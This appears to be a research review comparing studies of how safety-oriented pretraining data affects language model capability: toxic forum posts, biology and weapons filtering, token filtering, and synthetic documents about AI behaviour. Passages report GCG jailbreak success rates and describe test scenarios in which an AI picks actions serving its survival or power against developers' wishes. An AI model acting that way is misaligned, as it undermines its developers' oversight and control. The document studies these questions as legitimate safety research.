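An experiment needs four models to separate the effect of safety content from the effect of rewriting. Two train on original text and two on rewritten text, and one model in each pair also trains on safety content, such as warnings and explanations of harm. All four use the same source pages, model size and number of training tokens. The benchmark scores below are invented to show the calculation.

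| Invented scores | No safety content | With safety content |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | a = 50.0 | b = 49.6 |
| Rewritten text | c = 53.0 | d = 52.8 |

A study that trained only the first and last models would find a gain of 2.8 points, d − a, and could report a negative alignment tax. The other two models show that this would be a mistake. The average effect of safety content is

½[(b − a) + (d − c)] = ½(−0.4 − 0.2) = −0.3

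and the average effect of rewriting is

½[(c − a) + (d − b)] = ½(3.0 + 3.2) = 3.1

In this example, rewriting produces the whole gain and safety content lowers the score slightly. The design also shows whether the two changes interact. Safety content lowers the score by 0.4 points in original text and 0.2 in rewritten text, so the interaction is 0.2 points. A large positive interaction would mean that safety content lowers the score less, or raises it more, when a model has rewritten the surrounding text.

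Detecting an effect as small as 0.3 points would require repeated runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and researchers train k models for each cell, seed variation gives the average safety effect a standard error of σ/√k. Niklaus and colleagues measured seed variation in 72 runs and found values between 0.16 and 0.49 points. With σ = 0.3 and four runs per cell, the standard error is 0.15, so 16 runs would be barely enough to detect the 0.3-point effect. Sampling error from the choice of test questions would add to this error.

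The control for rewriting has to use the same rewriting model and formats as the safety version, with instructions to keep the facts and add no warnings. Otherwise, a difference between c and d could come from the style of the text. The safety content in the original-text cell should ideally be human-written, for example from public health sites, and the cell without safety content should contain ordinary text on similar subjects instead. The researchers would also have to test all four models for harmful behaviour, because they couldn't measure how safety affects capability if the safety content didn't make the models safer.

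The projects below each cover only part of this design, and possibly nobody has run all four cells. SafeLM has no model trained on pages rewritten without warnings. DatologyAI and Niklaus and colleagues tested rewriting alone, and the Safety Reflection Pretraining experiments tested safety judgments alone. Subtracting one project's effect from another's would be unreliable because their models, corpora and benchmarks differ.

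Tan and colleagues at Meta come closest to separating safety from better data. They continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model, training it to write the next 128 tokens of a document instead of predicting one token at a time. A stronger model judged candidate continuations, which could include the original text, a rewritten version and the trained model's own attempts, and training favoured the best one. This improved safety by a relative 18.5 percent over standard pretraining. In comparisons of overall quality, a judge preferred the new model's text up to 86.3 percent of the time.

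The quality experiments used SlimPajama, a filtered corpus, while the safety experiments used RedPajama passages selected for being unsafe. The judge in the safety experiments also rewarded quality, so the safety result combines the effects of rewarding safety and quality. Training on the same unsafe passages with a reward for quality alone would show how much the safety reward adds.

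## Adding toxic forum posts to clean training data

Most of the experiments described above removed, rewrote or labelled the harmful parts of ordinary web text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard instead started with fairly clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene messages. Benchmark scores hardly changed, though they should have fallen if removing harmful text makes a model more capable. Compared with models trained only on clean text, the models trained with the added posts were more toxic straight after pretraining but less toxic after post-training.

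### Six mixtures of web pages and forum posts

The Harvard team trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on six mixtures of text. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the total. The team trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. It considered 25 percent far too much for real use, but included it to be sure that the range contained the best proportion.

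*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) describes the source of the posts, a dataset of 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Anyone can post there without an account, and moderators do very little. Mendu and colleagues classified 2.1 percent of C4's pages as toxic, so even the "clean" models were trained on some toxic text.

All the models were trained on the same amount of C4, so none could do worse because it had less clean text. But adding the posts increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with the most toxic text also had 28 percent more training. Extra training usually raises scores, which could have masked some harm from the posts. Training a clean model on 25.7 billion tokens of C4 would have removed this confound.

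### Small changes in capability

On eight tests of common sense, science and reading, the models trained on the six mixtures all averaged between 51 and 52 percent accuracy. The largest change was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score was 58 percent without 4chan posts, 50 percent when they made up a tenth of the training text, and 57 percent when they made up a fifth. If toxic text had caused the drop, doubling the amount should not have reversed it, so the drop was probably noise. On ARC-Challenge the clean model scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing, so that test could not have revealed a loss.

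For MMLU, the team avoided the confound by comparing saved copies of the models that had all trained on the same number of tokens.

| Share of 4chan posts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% |
| 15% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 32.8% |
| 25% | 31.4% |

Extra training cannot explain this rise, because here the models with more 4chan text were trained on less of C4. If removing the posts is the safety intervention, the tax T is 1.6 points (32.8 − 31.2) against a baseline of 20 percent posts and 0.2 points against a baseline of 25 percent.

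MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points if their errors are independent. The 1.6-point rise is nearly three times that, but the standard error excludes seed variation, which two runs per mixture can barely measure. The score then fell by 1.4 points between the last two mixtures, so either the benefit ends abruptly or changes of this size can occur by chance. The Harvard researchers suggest in their main text that a moderate amount of toxic data can improve general capability, but in their appendix they treat the MMLU changes as slight fluctuations.

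The MMLU scores are also hard to interpret because they are so low. SafeLM's models were larger than the 4chan models, trained on about 30 times as many tokens, and did far better on other tests, yet they scored only 27 to 29 percent on MMLU. The two projects probably posed or scored the MMLU questions differently. When a model scores only a few points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, how it handles the question format can affect its score as much as its knowledge does.

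If the gain is real, toxicity may not be the cause. The Harvard team suggests that the posts made the language in C4 more varied. The posts also contain facts and arguments about current events, which C4 may cover less fully. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) assumes that toxic text can contain useful knowledge, and describes using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 4chan messages from the same dataset without the toxicity. Training a model on C4 plus rewritten posts would help show whether the subject matter or the abuse caused the gain. Posts from a forum moderated for politeness would be another useful control.

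The result is still evidence against a general rule that harmful text reduces capability. Up to a quarter of the training text came from an exceptionally toxic forum, and the models did about as well as before. This is consistent with the small gain that Longpre and colleagues found when they removed the least toxic pages from C4. Some safety filters could still improve capability, because filters on web text also remove spam and pornography, which may be worse training material than forum arguments.

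One ability, identifying toxic text, did improve consistently with more 4chan posts in the training data. The team tested it by showing each model four solved examples, then asking whether statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text about minority groups, were toxic. Longpre and colleagues had found the same relation when they removed toxic pages, so two quite different experiments support it.

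### Why a model might need toxic examples

A language model represents text as a long list of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so a text's position along one direction indicates, for example, how toxic it is. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Changing the activations along one direction then also changes how the model represents other concepts.

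The Harvard team measured the problem with a quantity it called entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, the entanglement of that feature is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. At 0.8, moving the activations one unit along the direction also moves them 0.8 units along, or against, one of the others.

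The team then tested whether features become more entangled when they are rare in the training data. It trained a tiny network on sequences from three artificial sources, each with its own rule for how four symbols follow one another. That gave the network twelve combinations of source and symbol to represent in only four dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

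√((N − M)/((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

The team trained the network ten times for each amount of data from the third source. The features of the well-represented sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. When the third source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the source's share of the data grew.

By analogy, a model trained on C4, which contains little toxic text, may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for other things. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for this idea. It reports that models represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, more cleanly as a direction when the two names often occur together in the pretraining text.

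The Harvard team looked for the effect in OLMo-1B using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. OLMo-1B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. The team trained one probe per head to predict human toxicity ratings of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, holding back a fifth of the texts for testing. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean model (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads were highly accurate. ToxiGen's text is machine-written, so the probes must have detected more than forum slang.

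However, the interval describes differences between heads, and heads in the same model are not independent. It does not measure how much the gap would vary if the team retrained both models. The probes measure how well a model separates toxic text from other text, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with directions for other concepts, which is what entanglement meant in the toy network. So the experiment supports the claim that toxic text improves a model's representation of toxicity, but gives less support to the claim that it makes this representation less entangled.

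A clearer representation seems to make a model safer mainly when the developer uses a method that relies on it. Sam and colleagues trained similar probes on their models and found that safe and harmful text were easiest to separate when safety data and warning tags were included from the start of pretraining. But starting early improved safety mainly when SafeBeam used the learned tag to choose between continuations.

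### Toxicity before and after treatment

To reduce toxicity, the Harvard team tried prompting the model for respectful output and steering it, by finding the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic text and shifting their activations away from toxicity while the model generates text. They also tested fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

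Each model continued 3,000 ToxiGen prompts, and Perspective API scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. The team also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
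| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was 8.1 points more toxic than the clean model, but after DPO it was 11.4 points less toxic. DPO lowered the clean model's toxicity score by only 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22, and it raised both models' loss by 0.11. The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, which contains preferences about general helpfulness, and this may be why DPO did so little for the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean one, and the difference could easily be chance.

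Adding more toxic posts did not always reduce toxicity further. With steering, toxicity was lowest when posts made up 10 percent of the text and rose at higher proportions, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the toxicity scores for 10, 15 and 20 percent were 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. The team probed only the clean model and the one with 25 percent posts, so its probe results do not explain why the best proportion was lower than 25 percent.

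### Comparing the tax at equal safety

Filtering out the 4chan posts would make a model more toxic after DPO, and the base models' MMLU scores show no gain in capability to compensate. A developer who tested only base models would conclude instead that filtering makes a model safer and lowers its MMLU score by perhaps a point. Adding the posts would therefore be the safety intervention, and it would also improve capability slightly if the MMLU gain is real and survives post-training. The loss results suggest that adding them reduces capability, because the model with 4chan text was worse at predicting web text by 0.02 both before and after DPO.

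Comparing the models at the same level of safety is more informative. To bring ToxiGen toxicity below 20, the clean model needs strong steering, which raises its loss from 2.60 to 2.88. The 4chan model needs only weak steering and ends with a loss of 2.65. Relative to the unsteered clean model, the alignment tax, measured as the increase in loss, falls from 0.28 to 0.05. By this measure, adding toxic text made the tax much smaller but did not produce a net gain in capability.

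The advantage is less consistent on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering performed nearly the same, with toxicity scores of 14.3 and 13.3 and losses of 2.85 and 2.88, respectively. The 4chan model did better with weaker steering, where both models had a toxicity score of about 20 but its loss was 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the clean model. After DPO, the 4chan model was again far less toxic, scoring 13.0 compared with the clean model's 29.7.

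These figures also weaken the entanglement explanation. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the 4chan model, the same amount of steering should do less damage to the rest of the model. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The 4chan model did better overall because each step of steering removed much more toxicity. Its very low toxicity score under strong steering may be partly misleading, since text from a badly damaged model can be harmless only because it makes little sense.

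The Harvard team also ran the GCG attack on 200 dangerous requests, because Perspective API scores do not measure whether a model will refuse them. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against the model trained on clean data and 82 percent against the model trained with added 4chan text. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 percent. With 200 requests, that 7.5-point difference is about one and a half standard errors, too small to show that toxic pretraining made the model more resistant.

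The model may also still be able to produce toxic text after treatment. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that DPO teaches a model to bypass the components that produce toxic text but does not remove them. The Harvard team accepted this evidence and argued that, since developers cannot easily remove a model's understanding of toxicity, they might as well improve it. That argument is strongest when the developer controls the model. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the steering, and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on C4 alone. The team did not test whether its models stayed less toxic after further fine-tuning.

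### Related experiments in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with larger models or another source of toxic text, but other studies have tested parts of its argument. SafeLM and its follow-up had already suggested that a model trained only on the safest text is easier to misuse, but they used rewritten pages and refusals rather than raw abuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its findings as consistent with a benefit from toxic text, but they concern writing about how AI systems behave, so they are not a replication either.

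Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report the closest test of whether pretraining text can have effects on safety that appear only after post-training, in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens from different sources. One source contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, all the copies refused harmful requests about equally often.

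The models then went through DPO on UltraFeedback, the same preference data that the Harvard team used. All of them refused less afterward, but the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points over three runs in the copy trained on ordinary educational web pages, compared with 24.0 in the copy trained on the safety text. Training on mathematical text or a differently filtered web corpus did not reduce the drop, so better text in general is unlikely to be the cause. The safety text included both critiques and harmful examples, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

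The safety text reduced the average score on four capability benchmarks by about 0.9 points. The model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found little or no difference in how harmful its outputs were.

Lu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that results from small experiments hold for large models. The protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion others, 3.0 points when they came after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points when they came after 4 trillion. The largest 4chan mixture added 5.6 billion tokens, which would be 0.14 percent of a 4-trillion-token corpus. Keeping posts at 10 percent of that corpus would take 400 billion tokens.

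But a large model may not need the extra posts. If about 4 percent of its web text is toxic, as Mendu and colleagues found for FineWeb, 4 trillion tokens of that text would already include about 160 billion toxic tokens. The clean models in the Harvard experiment were trained on perhaps 0.4 billion. If the number of toxic examples matters more than their share of the data, the 4chan result is more relevant to whether developers should filter toxic text than to whether they should add it.

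The timing of the safety test also matters for image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering unsafe pictures out of pretraining data caused no systematic loss of image quality. Later fine-tuning, even on only safe pictures, raised the share of unsafe images the models generated at every level of filtering. A test straight after pretraining would therefore have overstated how safe the finished system was. Filtering did make the models safer at first, so the study supports testing after post-training but not adding unsafe material to pretraining data.

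The need for harmful examples may be specific to toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining text of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as a model pretrained with the medical text, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Insults and threats mostly use common words, so a model has to learn from context which uses are toxic.

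## Removing dangerous biology and weapons knowledge

Some filters target one narrow subject, such as the biology behind dangerous viruses. This knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without that part should lack it. Much of the filtered text is scientific papers, which are rarely low-quality, so removing them should not improve quality and might slightly reduce it.

Three projects that tested filters for dangerous biology or weapons knowledge found little or no loss of capability outside the target subject and closely related ones. In one project, some filtered models also scored higher on average, but most of that gain came from a single unstable benchmark.

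### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, the strictly filtered web corpus, and then on another 50 billion in midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses higher-quality or specialised text. Half of the midtraining text was new web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and Flan, a collection of solved tasks.

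The researchers started from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers and then rechecked each one, which left 6,178 terms. Some are specific to virology, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", are common in ordinary biology and medicine. Any document with at least two of these terms was a candidate for removal.

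The strong filter removed every candidate document, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed the candidates to a small classifier, which removed 4.96 percent of the documents in that stage. The version of the filter that needed the most compute used 0.83 percent as much as training the model did.

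Most of the removed text was probably harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.5, it removed only candidates it rated more likely dangerous than not. These made up 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed. The weak filter's stricter threshold caught a news article about oil prices and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament, apparently because both mentioned the Covid pandemic.

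### Scores with and without the filter

The table shows the unfiltered model and five filtered ones. "List" means the keyword list alone, and "both" means the list followed by the classifier. The harmful knowledge score comes from a version of WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Guessing on this version gives a score of 25 percent. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

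| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Harmful knowledge | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| List (strong filter) | List | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| List (weak filter) | Both | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Both | Both | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
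| Both | List | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |
| Both, threshold 0.5 | Both, threshold 0.5 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 | 55.83 |

O'Brien and colleagues also split MMLU into biology and other subjects, but they report those results only in a bar chart. They saw no apparent net loss outside biology.

Under the strong filter, LAMBADA and HellaSwag rose by about 0.2 points each. Under the weak filter, PIQA rose by 0.4 points and LAMBADA by 7.0, while HellaSwag was unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* reports only in its abstract that no degradation was observed, but an appendix suggests that filtering may improve performance significantly. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the training, also reports improvements on some benchmarks in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, along with slight losses on MMLU under the strong filter.

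All five filtered models scored below the baseline on MMLU. The two lowest scores, each about 1.7 points below the baseline, came from the models whose midtraining text was filtered with the keyword list alone. The list removed many academic papers from that text, and MMLU consists of academic questions, so a small real drop from filtering is plausible.

Biology questions alone could hardly account for a loss of that size. The four subjects that O'Brien and colleagues classed as biology make up about 5 percent of MMLU, so accuracy on them would have had to fall by about 33 points to lower the total by 1.7. A model that started near 50 percent would then score well below chance on those subjects. Some of the loss may have come from anatomy, nutrition and clinical medicine, which they counted as non-biology, and some may be noise.

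### The gain on LAMBADA

The weak filter raised the four-benchmark average by 1.83 points, 1.74 of which came from a gain of about seven points on LAMBADA. That gain is far larger than sampling error would produce, but it doesn't show that the filtered model understood text better.

In a separate test in the same paper, the unfiltered model scored 51.87 on LAMBADA instead of 47.08, and the weak-filter model scored 54.10. That reduces the weak-filter model's gain over the unfiltered model from 7.0 points to 2.2.

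Before midtraining, the unfiltered model was better at predicting last words. EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives it a score of 63.03 at that stage, compared with 60.82 for the model filtered with the keyword list. Midtraining then lowered the unfiltered model's score by 16 points and the filtered model's, under the weak filter, by 7. The filtered model finished ahead because it lost less of this ability in midtraining, not because it improved. Differences between the two midtraining mixtures may have caused the smaller loss.

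O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, to check that the filtered model wasn't simply unfamiliar with the test format. Scores also rose on LAMBADA, which has no answer options, to 61.58 for the baseline and 61.73 for the filtered model, almost closing the gap between them.

| After multiple-choice training | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
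|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.57 | 75.69 | 61.58 | 55.68 | 59.13 |
| Weak filter | 41.58 | 76.22 | 61.73 | 55.70 | 58.81 |

After a short round of extra training, the weak filter went from 1.8 points ahead to 0.3 points behind. A real improvement in general ability should have lasted through so little training.

### What took the place of the removed text

All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models made up for the removed text by going slightly beyond one pass over their pretraining data. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter left about 458 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, and the model trained on about 9 percent of the remaining text twice.

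For the weak filter's midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of dangerous content, but the result also includes the effect of the replacement documents.

Replacing filtered documents with other text can hide a loss in capability. A developer with good text to spare can swap each removed paper for another good document and lose almost nothing. A developer who already trains on all the good text available may lose more from the same filter.

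The data that fills the gap left by filtering can also raise benchmark scores. If general web pages replace virology papers, the model trains on more text about everyday situations, which PIQA and HellaSwag test. Removing papers from the midtraining mixture without substituting similar documents gives Flan a larger share, and Flan's solved tasks resemble benchmark questions. Neither effect depends on whether the removed papers were dangerous.

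A better control, which O'Brien and colleagues did not train, would be a model whose training data had the same number of harmless scientific papers removed at random and the gap filled in the same way. If its scores changed as much as the filtered model's, the cause would be the change in the data mixture.

### How small a loss could show

A loss 2.8 times the standard error of the difference has about an 80 percent chance of being significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table applies this rule to the public test sets, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

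| Test | Questions | Standard error of the difference | Smallest loss likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Average of these four | – | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| School and college biology in MMLU | 454 | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |

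Seed variation would raise these thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of filters, but the scores before midtraining hint at how large this variation is. The list followed by the classifier removed fewer documents than the list alone, yet its average fell 1.3 points below the baseline, while the average for the list alone fell 0.2. If removing text caused these losses, the list alone should have lost more, so chance can probably move the average by about a point.

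The experiment is therefore good evidence against a loss of several points in general ability, but it could easily have missed a loss of one point. It provides little evidence about biology, where this filter should reduce ability most, because a drop of five points on school and college biology would probably have looked like noise.

The benchmarks also leave out most of what the removed papers teach. PIQA and HellaSwag do not test the knowledge a model needs to answer a biologist's questions about hepatitis or vaccine design. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may affect the models in ways that standard benchmarks do not measure.

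### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar experiment with a wider target in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained pairs of models with and without the filter. They built each filtered dataset from a larger pool, replacing the removed documents with new ones so that both models had the same number of examples. The comparison therefore doesn't measure any harm from having less text to train on.

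Chen and colleagues' filter was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better than this filter at recognising harmful documents in a test set the researchers had generated with language models. When they removed only documents that both classifiers flagged, the model trained on the remaining data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

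With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the share of above-chance performance that remained was

(30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic reports this as a 33 percent relative reduction. The absolute reduction is 2.9 points, and the model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They plotted these results relative to the unfiltered model and did not report scores. The mathematics results were noisy, with losses at some filter thresholds and gains at others, so a gain at one threshold is weak evidence of an improvement, and Chen and colleagues did not claim one.

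Filtering was most likely to lower scores in chemistry and biology, and an overly aggressive filter did. MMLU has only about 750 school and college questions on the two subjects. The difference between two models on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a loss as large as the 2.9-point drop in weapons knowledge could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues also tried several thresholds and highlighted one with a favourable balance, which tends to make the drop in capability look smaller than it would in a fresh test.

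### Filtering single tokens

If a long article on farming includes two sentences about a disease, a document filter has to either keep those sentences or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford's method removes only the tokens about the unwanted subject. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

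Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into features that people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce these labels and used it to label the full corpus.

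The researchers handled the marked tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads a medical token but is not trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder also hides the token from the model, which makes the surrounding text less coherent. Neither method puts other text in the token's place, so any gain cannot come from substitute documents, as it might in the document-level experiments.

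Rathi and Radford compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents in models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering did less damage to the models' ability to predict the text of biology papers. They then tested models with 1.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice exams. Token filtering left these models near chance on two medical exams and slightly reduced their biology scores, with no visible loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

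Token filtering and document filtering both made learning medicine less efficient, and the effect grew with model size. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and as well as the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30.

It is less clear how the harm to neighbouring subjects changes with scale. The smaller models did too poorly on exams to compare, so the exam results cover only one size. More aggressive filters gave larger models a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but they worsened predictions of non-medical text at every size tested. Rathi and Radford expect large models to recover most of the other knowledge from the text that remains. Mohri and colleagues found that large models eventually did better with unfiltered text, so some loss may remain even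 then.

None of these results shows a negative alignment tax. The text came from FineWeb-Edu because models trained on ordinary FineWeb had learned too little medicine to test. FineWeb-Edu is made up of useful explanations, so the filter was removing useful text, and the best possible result was no loss of capability in other areas.

### What developers disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers use some filtering of pretraining data for safety. Outsiders can rarely tell how much it reduces capability. In 2025 EleutherAI noted that some model reports, including the one for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, mentioned such filtering, but that none described the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect on capability.

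A filtered model's benchmark score does not show how the filter affected its capability, because nobody outside the company knows what the same model would have scored without the filter. Chen and colleagues published a paired comparison, but it used experimental models, whose size they describe only as medium, rather than a released version of Claude.

EleutherAI attributes the silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Cost is another obstacle, since a proper comparison requires pretraining the model twice. Each run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and the compute contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. The resulting models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

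## Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems

Developers can also leave a corpus intact and add text that shows how an AI system should behave. Several studies in 2026 tested this, and their models mostly chose better actions in written scenarios. None found a gain in capability. The most detailed results show average losses of about 2 to 5 points when the text was added to an unfiltered corpus, although chance may account for much of the loss.

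### Stories of good and bad conduct

The web contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn that AI assistants behave this way, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining*, a study led by Geodesic Research, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM and midtrained on another 50 billion.

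The Geodesic team first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writings about AI safety. Each question describes a situation, such as an AI designing its successor, and offers two actions: an aligned one that respects the developers' wishes and a misaligned one that serves the AI's survival or power.

Other language models then turned 2,671 of these questions into news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The AI chooses the aligned action in some documents and the misaligned one in others, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect of the documents carried over to new situations.

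One model received aligned documents in both pretraining (5 billion tokens) and midtraining (0.5 billion), which made up about 1 percent of its text. Two others received only 0.5 billion tokens, one during midtraining and the other in a short extra stage after it. The team added misaligned documents to other models in the same three ways. It also made a filtered corpus by using a keyword list to remove text about AI. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap with repeated documents from the rest.

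All the models then went through the same post-training, consisting of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results when the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, questions with documents |
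|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better than removing text about AI, and a tenth as many documents had nearly the same effect if they were added late in training. The benefit extended to the textbook questions, so the models had not simply memorised answers. But the questions were easy to judge. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when prompted to be a good assistant.

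The documents also had to resemble the test to help much. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion improved the scores much less than documents about high-stakes decisions did. When the team fine-tuned its models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on other subjects, regardless of their pretraining.

Spreading documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made the post-trained model safer than the model trained on unfiltered data. This resembles the 4chan result, but it depended on timing. When the same kind of documents came late in training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42 or 43 percent of the time.

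### Where the capability scores fell

The Geodesic team tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks, including PopQA, which tests recall of facts, and CUTE, which tests spelling.

| Text about AI | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% | 62% | 11% | 33% | 49% |
| Filtered out | 53% | 83% | 35% | 65% | 61% | 10% | 28% | 48% |
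| Aligned documents throughout | 51% | 74% | 30% | 55% | 62% | 10% | 31% | 45% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 47% | 83% | 37% | 58% | 62% | 11% | 32% | 47% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 47% | 83% | 36% | 63% | 61% | 10% | 32% | 47% |

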